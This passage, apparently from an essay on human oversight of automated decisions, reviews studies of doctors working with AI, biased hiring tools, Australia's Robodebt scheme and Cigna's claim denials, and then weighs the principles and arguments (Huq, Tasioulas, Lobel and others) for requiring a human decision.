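The AI alone was right in 644 of the study's 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better to accept every answer. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong (34%), but wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right (10%). In total they made 128 errors, compared with 92 for the AI alone. This matches the worked example, but with real doctors. However, they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and may have been more attached to it than a reviewer would be. The AI was also an open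 model well behind today's best.

Showing sources helped the physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

A stronger model produced a similar result. In a randomised study by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*, 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone, partly because the doctors left out useful advice that the AI had given them. The doctors also knew things that the AI missed, so adding all of its recommendations to their own would have scored higher than either their actual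 plans or the AI's advice to them.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own, but doctors with AI again weren't clearly better than the AI alone. All these doctors worked from written cases, whereas a doctor seeing a real patient may notice something that nobody has written down.

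### Correcting bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals stop a biased system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 other people whom the researchers had already asked to do sums under time pressure and to decide how much of a small loan to repay.

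The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. Some worked alone. Others got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

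Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

Participants picked the applicant with a clearly higher grade only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply obeying the AI. Most would have earned more by always following it, whichever one they had. They often overruled it, but partly to suit their own preferences, and this didn't cancel out its bias.

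The experiment involved only a few euros. It rewarded people for picking strong performers, which gave them a reason to use a biased prediction if it was accurate. Real employers give recruiters a similar reason. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

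A recruiter comparing two applicants can't easily see discrimination, because there is often a plausible reason to prefer either one. The bias shows up when someone counts the results of several hundred choices. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring outcomes, including decisions to override, instead of relying on individual overseers.

### Hearing the person affected

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an authority stops asking people about their circumstances. From 2015, the government used an automated process to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The process spread each person's annual income from tax office records evenly over the year and compared it with the benefits paid each fortnight.

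Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Robodebt would average her income to 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the whole year, including the months when she had no work, so she would seem to owe money. It would also have spread the ski instructor's winter wages over the summer, whereas her bank looked at too few months of her income.

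The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to recipients, as Joel Townsend, who directs university law clinics, told the legal magazine LSJ. To disprove a debt, a person might have to find payslips from years earlier.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the law on calculating income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

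Some people who were issued debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme got a human to reconsider their case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal's decisions helped the people who had appealed, while the government kept using the same calculation on everyone else. A right to a hearing protects only the people who use it, unless the authority must also correct the faults that hearings reveal.

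The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped only if they had more information than the automated system used. An official who approved each debt after looking at the same averaged income would have confirmed most of the debts.

Another weakness of relying on appeals is that few people make them. The health research organisation KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal health insurance marketplace denied in 2023. *How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) nevertheless proposes bringing in human experts only on appeal. This has the same advantage as the arrangement in the last row of the table above, because a reviewer who sees mostly doubtful cases has fewer correct decisions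 to wrongly overturn. But it works only if the people harmed by the machine's mistakes are the ones who appeal, and many of them may be ill, busy or unaware that they can.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system that compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for particular diagnoses. When a claim didn't match the list, a company doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file. Citing internal records, the journalists reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

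These are journalists' findings, and no public inquiry has tested them as the Royal Commission tested Robodebt. Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Patients could still be left with the bill. A lawsuit alleges that Cigna broke California law by denying claims without a proper medical review. In 2025, a federal judge let part of the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true.

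If the reported average is right, the doctors weren't checking individual claims in any useful sense. But they may not have made the denials less accurate, since they changed so little. Their signatures put a doctor's name on decisions that the software had in effect already made.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Someone who signs decisions made by a machine may also have to answer for its mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

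One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the system, when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. The operators did make the accident worse, but within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

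In a moral crumple zone, unlike a responsibility gap, somebody does take the blame, but unfairly. A rule that requires a named human can close a responsibility gap by creating a crumple zone. Elish's description at least partly fits Uber's fatal 2018 crash, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. Whoever approved the strike on the school in Minab could face the same treatment.

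No official had approved the individual debts under Robodebt, so there was no obvious junior official to blame, and the Royal Commission criticised the ministers and senior officials who had set up and defended the scheme. A human in the loop might have made it harder to see who was responsible. But it still took a Royal Commission to establish responsibility, and most faulty systems never get that kind of inquiry.

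### Do such rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments should use algorithms. It concludes that they rely on human overseers to do things that, according to most of the evidence, people can't do reliably. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

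Green argues that these rules also do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed algorithm is safe and by shifting blame from the agency's leaders to front-line staff. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, accepted the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, despite knowing of serious doubts about them, because judges kept their discretion. Green says that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to get public approval before they start using the algorithm.

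It is harder to show that oversight rules legitimise bad systems than that overseers miss mistakes. Without such a rule, an agency might abandon a flawed algorithm, or it might run it with no human at all. Australia's government ran Robodebt for four years without the reassurance such a rule gives. Green doesn't want to leave governments with autonomous algorithms. His demand for evidence is useful even if these rules don't legitimise bad systems, because it would make agencies find out whether their overseers are any good.

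Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add a human carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who is strong in that area, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both.

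But Crootof and colleagues think a human in the loop can succeed without improving accuracy. A person may be there to take over in an emergency, to treat someone with dignity, to justify a decision or to slow the process down. They want lawmakers to choose the role and then regulate the whole system of people and machines so that the person can perform it. At Cigna, for example, a doctor meant to slow down denials would need a limit on how many to sign in an hour, while a doctor meant to correct them would need the patient's file.

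Green's proposal and theirs fit together well, since an agency could state what its human is there to do and then show that people in that position do it. The proposals differ most when having a human involved has value apart from the result. A judge who listens to a defendant may be worth having even if the sentence stays the same, and no study of accuracy could disprove that.

### Information, authority and time

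Researchers have many ideas about what overseers need. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list an understanding of the system, the power to intervene, enough time and clear responsibilities, but acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet well understood. The evidence for these four conditions is uneven.

**Independent information has the best support.** *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with American child protection workers, covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five had to decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, they could consult an algorithm's risk score, based on past records. They were free to ignore the score, and they also had the new allegation, which it didn't take into account.

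When teams had access to the tool, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They didn't simply follow the scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool freed them to concentrate on what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but legal and practical obstacles prevented the researchers from testing this. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from extra information and how much from deciding as a group.

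Extra information helps only people who use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. The more successful judges may have been better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. A second opinion also adds little if it is wrong on the same cases as the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that hospitals should therefore check whether their doctors and their AI make mistakes on the same cases.

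Reviewers can't correct a machine without the authority to overrule it, but that authority isn't enough. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment were completely free to overrule the AI and often did, but this didn't remove the bias. The experiment didn't test whether people overrule a machine more wisely when the law protects them from dismissal, as the Platform Work Directive does.

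The evidence on time is the weakest. Some minimum is necessary, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but more time doesn't reliably lead to better checking. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI repeated a pathologist's own mistake, the pathologist became more attached to that mistake, and time pressure weakened this effect. In Wu and colleagues' study of treatment plans, physicians who exchanged more messages with the AI didn't produce better plans.

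An organisation can test how well its own reviewers perform. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A bank or an insurer could likewise add to its reviewers' ordinary work some machine decisions that it already knows to be right or wrong. It would then know how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewers fix and how many of its correct decisions they overturn.

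## Which principles explain where the lines are drawn?

Human reviewers often make an accurate machine's results worse, so accuracy can't be the only reason so many rules require a human. Judges, campaigners and philosophers have offered several other reasons. Most sound convincing in the case their supporters have in mind, but a good explanation should also hold in other cases. We can test each one by using it to predict when a society will insist that a human make or approve a decision before it takes effect.

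| Principle | It predicts a human decision when |
|---|---|
| Severity | A mistake could do grave harm that is hard to undo |
| Performance | No good evidence shows that a machine does the job better |
| Discretion | The decider has discretion over how to treat someone, or must make a value judgement |
| Accountability | Nobody, not even a firm or a public body, would otherwise answer for a mistake |
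| Respect | The decision judges someone's character or conduct, or picks them out to be killed |
| Hearing | The person affected could say something that changes the result |
| Democratic authority | The decision exercises public power |
| Incumbents' interests | The people who now decide would lose from automation and have the influence to stop it |
| Granting and refusing | The decision refuses something that a person asked for |

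### Eight cases

In two of the eight cases, the decision clearly stays with a human. Parole boards decide whom to release, and several American states allow only a physician or another professional to deny insurance cover. In five others, a machine may decide. EU lenders can let software refuse a loan if they meet certain conditions and offer a review. Austria pays family allowance automatically, and machines screen eyes, drive taxis and shoot down missiles.

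Striking a person is the doubtful case, because no treaty requires a human to approve each attack. The table lists it as a human decision because 98 states want binding rules and the Pentagon requires a senior review for weapons that target people but not for most missile defence. In the table, H means human, M means machine, and bold marks a wrong prediction.

| | Parole | Refusing a loan | Granting a simple benefit | Denying insurance | Eye screening | Driving a taxi | Intercepting a missile | Striking a person | Correct |
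|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current line | H | M | M | H | M | M | M | H | |
| Severity | H | M | M | H | **H** | **H** | **H** | H | 5 of 8 |
| Performance | **M** | M | M | H | M | M | M | H | 7 of 8 |
| Discretion | H | **H** | M | H | M | M | M | H | 7 of 8 |
| Accountability | **M** | M | M | **M** | M | M | M | H | 6 of 8 |
| Respect | H | **H** | M | **M** | M | M | M | H | 6 of 8 |
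| Hearing | H | **H** | M | H | M | M | M | **M** | 6 of 8 |
| Democratic authority | H | M | **H** | **M** | M | M | **H** | H | 5 of 8 |
| Incumbents' interests | **M** | M | M | H | **H** | **H** | M | **M** | 4 of 8 |
| Granting and refusing | H | **H** | M | H | – | – | – | – | 3 of 4 |

Several of these entries are judgement calls, and the scores are close. Someone who answered "machine" every time would get five out of eight, so five or six is not an impressive score.

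### Severity and accuracy

The severity of a possible mistake doesn't explain why machines are allowed to decide in self-driving taxis, eye screening and missile defence, where a mistake can kill or blind someone. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) complains that lawmakers are more inclined to require a human when the stakes are higher. That describes many recent bills, but not these three cases.

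The severity of possible harm can favour either human or machine control. If driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, then the worse the injuries, the stronger the case for the taxis. Severity is a reason to keep a human in control only if there is already another reason to prefer one.

Accuracy is a better explanation of where the lines are drawn, and parole is the only case it doesn't fit. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites studies suggesting that algorithms make fewer mistakes than judges about whom to release before trial, though other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by a particular person. Parole decisions depend on similar forecasts, yet few Americans would leave them to AI.

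If a decision is kept under human control because machines aren't accurate enough, the rule should loosen as the machines improve. This is a better test of the accuracy explanation than whether it correctly predicts where the line is, which it could do without being the reason. The rules for taxis do loosen this way, since California allows Waymo on city streets, where its software has a good record, but not yet on freeways. The state laws that require a physician in insurance decisions probably wouldn't, because they make no exception for better software.

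Accuracy also doesn't explain why some people refuse a machine they know is better, as more than a quarter did in Bigman and Gray's experiment.

### Where the other principles go wrong

Discretion explains every case except the loan. Banks have plenty of discretion over whom to refuse, since no law obliges them to lend to anyone, yet EU law lets software refuse applicants. Legislators seem to worry more about discretion when a public authority has it. Germany bars its authorities from fully automating discretionary decisions but has no such rule for banks.

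A weakness of this principle is that an organisation can remove discretion on paper. An insurer is supposed to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. It could instead list the acceptable tests for each diagnosis, as Cigna reportedly did, and argue that no judgment is needed. The decision would then look suitable for a machine, even though the patient's situation hasn't changed.

If accountability were the principle, we would expect societies to require a human decision only for strikes on people, because a bank, an insurer or a prison service can answer for its software in the other cases. But the American insurance laws require a professional who could lose a licence, not just a company that can pay damages.

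Legislators let machines refuse loans but put people in charge of denying health insurance claims. A principle of respect would lead to the opposite rules, because a credit score rates how trustworthy someone is, while an insurance denial is a decision about a treatment and not the patient's character.

The hearing principle explains loans better than the table suggests. The ski instructor does get a hearing, but only after the software refuses her. The principle doesn't explain strikes, because a human gunner doesn't listen to the target either.

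The principle of democratic authority covers too many decisions, since paying a child benefit and defending a warship are also exercises of public power. If it applied only when the state coerces or kills someone, insurance would be the only case it missed.

The interests of the people who now make the decisions explain the least. Eye specialists and taxi drivers had work to protect, but they lost some of it to machines anyway. Lobel describes a California bill that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Supporters presented it as both a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truckers, but the governor vetoed it in 2023 and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobbying sometimes matters, though. California's medical association sponsored the state's insurance law.

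### Machines grant, humans refuse

Canada's immigration department follows this principle more explicitly than most authorities. Its software never refuses anyone, but for some types of application the department can automate the entire approval, including the final decision, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

*AllotNet*, a proposed system for distributing humanitarian aid, has the same rule. The software ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own" (*AllotNet* (2026)). The stated reason is that technology can change aid work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. This argument rests on how severe the mistake is, and it works only if wrong approvals do little harm. A wrongly approved parole could lead to someone's death,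 so parole boards decide on releases as well as refusals.

The principle would save insurers a lot of work. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for Medicare patients, approved more than 93% of requests for advance authorisation from 2019 to 2023. The researchers it quotes see opportunities to automate such approvals fully. If software could handle all of them, people would need to review only about 7% of requests.

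But software that can't refuse an application can still make a refusal more likely. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a study that found automated sorting shapes the outcome of visa applications long before an officer signs a refusal. The officer legally makes the decision, but the result may be due mostly to the software.

Some legislators have rejected the principle. The EU dropped it from the GDPR, and Louisiana has reversed it for parole, where software can rule out a hearing but only the board can release a prisoner.

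### A combination that fits

Severity and discretion explain where societies insist on a human much better together than separately. Suppose a society insists on one only when a decision could do grave harm *and* involves discretion or a value judgement. That rule gives the right answer in all eight cases. Parole, insurance denials and strikes on people meet both conditions. Taxis, eye screening and missile defence could do grave harm but leave little discretion over how to treat anyone. A bank has discretion over a loan, but a rejected applicant can usually try another bank, which limits the harm. A decision about a simple benefit meets neither condition.

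It's easy to find two principles out of nine that fit eight cases when the answers are already known, so the combination also has to work for cases outside the table. It often does. For example, it predicts that people will insist that a human decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or close a platform worker's account, but will let a defibrillator act alone.

The last principle is performance. When a decision is not both grave and discretionary, societies may let a machine make it, but usually only after the machine has been shown to work. This principle explains why California treats Waymo's cars differently on city streets and freeways, which severity and discretion would not explain.

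**These three principles leave several lines unexplained:**

- A German official must decide whether a café can put tables on the pavement, though little is at stake.
- The EU AI Act will require two people to confirm a biometric match, although whether two faces match is a question of fact. Doubts about accuracy may be the reason.
- British employers may let software reject job applicants, even though hiring requires judgement and can change someone's life. They only have to offer a review.
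- Louisiana lets a score decide who gets a parole hearing.

The British and Louisiana rules show that a legislature can automate decisions that most people want humans to make. Whether it does so depends on who is in power and how much they care about speed, cost or appearing tough on crime, so no principle about the decision itself will predict it.

### Explaining a line and justifying it

Even a complete explanation of where the lines are drawn wouldn't show that they are in the right place. We can explain a line by looking at who drew it and what would make them move it, but to justify it we need reasons that would hold no matter who had drawn it. Shany's (2023) talk on international law, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, mostly examined how people have justified such a right and didn't propose a new standard for how they should.

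A line can be defensible even if the motives behind it were unflattering. Many supporters of California's truck bill wanted to save jobs, but the rule would still be a good one if human operators prevented crashes. Lobel makes a similar point when she asks lawmakers to separate the question of whether automated trucks are safe from the question of what to do for truckers who lose their jobs. Russian and American objections help to explain why there is no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but they don't establish whether a treaty would be better than guidelines.

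A legislature may also draw a line badly out of sincere concern for the people affected, for example by requiring human review when the reviewers add more errors than they remove. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq writes that the city gave in to community pressure and returned the decisions to people, who found defective pipes far less often. Residents' distrust explains the change, but would justify it only if they had a reason strong enough to outweigh leaving defective pipes in the ground longer.

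### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a general justification for a right to have a human decide when governments make decisions about individuals, and found none. People design and train every automated decision system, so he took the right to mean that a human must get involved after the machine has assessed the person.

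He began with accuracy. If a machine makes fewer mistakes overall, a right to an accurate decision is no reason to prefer a human. The machine's mistakes may fall more heavily on one racial group, but so can a human's, and the human may make more mistakes in total.

Catherine Taylor's case is the most troubling for Huq's argument. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because a conscientious employee looked into it. Huq accepts that human review can help someone like Taylor, but argues that adding it everywhere could harm the other people the system serves. It might be better to give officials a reason to fix the records and the software.

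Huq also doubts that humans always treat people with more dignity than machines do. A welfare applicant may have to expose her problems to a powerful stranger who ranks her in minutes and might simply dislike her. A machine's impersonal answer could be less humiliating. Some people hope a human will show them mercy, but officials may choose whether to give it, so nobody has a right to it.

Another objection to machines is that they judge people by statistics about groups. Huq replies that human officials don't always have individual evidence either. He gives more weight to the idea that requiring human decisions slows governments down, which could be valuable if it limited the use of armed drones. But this is a reason to design institutions carefully. An individual right is a poor tool for that because it depends on who happens to complain, and regular audits would catch more errors.

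Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. That would have helped Taylor if the standard covered the records the software searched. It might not help the ski instructor, whose bank's tool could be well calibrated for borrowers in general but wrong about seasonal workers.

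The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports Huq's approach and suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. But Huq thought machines were unsuitable where there isn't enough data and for decisions with an ethical component, including many court decisions. This view is close to the principle of discretion.

His limit on ethical decisions was based on what machine learning could do in 2020, when the systems he had in mind mostly predicted outcomes from past data. Language models can now write a reasoned answer to a moral question. Anyone who still wants to reserve such questions for humans needs an argument that doesn't depend on what machines can't do.

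### Tasioulas and the reasons for a human judge

The philosopher Tasioulas (2024) makes most of such an argument in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He defends human judges where machines look strongest, in applying the law consistently. In one American study of asylum cases assigned at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An unchanging algorithm would at least give identical cases the same answer.

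The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that only results matter. If expert lawyers found a machine's opinions as persuasive as a human judge's, he would in principle let it replace the judge. Tasioulas replies that we often care how someone reaches a decision as well as what they decide. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have a wise parent do it, even if the parent would choose better. He thinks law exists to guide people who can understand and act on reasons, and that a court should treat them accordingly, which he thinks a machine judge would not fully do.

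One principle is that litigants are owed the legal reasons for a decision, and those must be the reasons that produced it. Researchers found that a system trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Similarly, software might predict the result of a patent case from the names of the judge and the law firms, then write an excellent legal opinion that had nothing to do with how it reached the result.

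**Answerability** is a more basic problem, because it would remain even if the machine's reasons were sound and clear. A human judge can answer for a decision to the person it affects. The officials who bought a machine judge can answer for using it, but none of them decided the particular case. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors, though she herself would prefer the algorithm.

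Tasioulas calls the last value reciprocity. Citizens use their reason to follow the law, and judges use theirs to apply it, so each recognises the other as someone who can understand and follow rules. His argument resembles the one that only someone who could stand trial should judge others, but it depends on a shared ability to reason rather than a shared risk of punishment.

Critics can object that Tasioulas compares real machines with ideal judges, since human judges also invent reasons after the fact. He answers that human judges could at least meet the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That hope is little comfort to an asylum seeker whose judge admits one applicant in twenty. Of his three points, explanation is the weakest, because better technology might solve the problem, and answerability is the strongest, because no gain in accuracy affects it.

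He acknowledges that his argument isn't a complete case against machine judges. A country with a years-long backlog of cases might reasonably accept them for some disputes, and he expects their acceptability to depend on the area of law and the stakes. His argument also doesn't extend easily to private companies. A bank that refuses a loan isn't applying the law to someone's conduct, so his reasons for requiring a human judge are weaker reasons for requiring a human loan officer.

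### Newer arguments

*The right to human decision*, a paper on law and ethics, reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's people have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision. It distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions altogether. An argument that justifies one of these rights may not justify the others.

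*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends excluding machines from decisions only where a person's most basic interests are at stake, especially life and liberty. It argues that such a decision can be unjust even if experts agree that the machine was right, because a moral agent has to take responsibility for it. This argument supports having humans decide on parole and on strikes against people. It also seems to rule out letting a machine sentence someone even if that person would prefer it, which is harder to accept.

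*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) gives a reason for human control in war that applies even if autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. The laws of war permit an army to attack enemy soldiers but don't require it to. A soldier with a lawful target in her sights may still decide not to fire, and Shany and Shereshevsky consider that freedom essential to keeping humanity in war. They worry that a machine would use force to the full extent the law allows.

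An army could program its weapons to be more restrained than the law requires, so this worry doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. But programmed restraint is a rule written in advance, and it can't cover cases no one foresaw. The argument also explains why missile defence seems different, since nobody has a moral reason to spare a missile.

Two other works support a right to contest decisions more than a ban on machines making them. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, argues that an insurer injures a customer by denying a claim without meaningful human review or an adequate explanation, even if the denial was correct. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using opaque systems can violate this duty. A transparent system might therefore be acceptable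 where an opaque one isn't, even if humans are equally involved in both.

*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026), however, concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to achieve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity. It recommends involving people "before, after, and above the loop" instead. For example, a bank might ask seasonal workers about its scoring rules before adopting them, give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result, and have someone monitor refusals across all customers. The ski instructor would probably gain more from being consulted about the rules than from an officer who approves refusals one by one.

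Lobel goes further and proposes a right to demand automation where it outperforms people, and sometimes a ban on human intervention. Aviation already has a rule of this kind. Airliners may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and have sufficiently accurate instruments. She thinks much of the resistance to automation comes from a bias towards the familiar. Her proposal would suit eye screening, where a patient who can't get a specialist appointment could insist on being screened by a machine.

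The test of whether a machine outperforms a human is harder to apply to parole or sentencing, because it requires a goal that people agree on. Lobel counts COMPAS-style risk scores as a success because she thinks the evidence shows that they reduce racial bias overall. Even if she is right, reducing bias doesn't answer the objection from the Loomis case that a forecast can't show how much punishment someone deserves.
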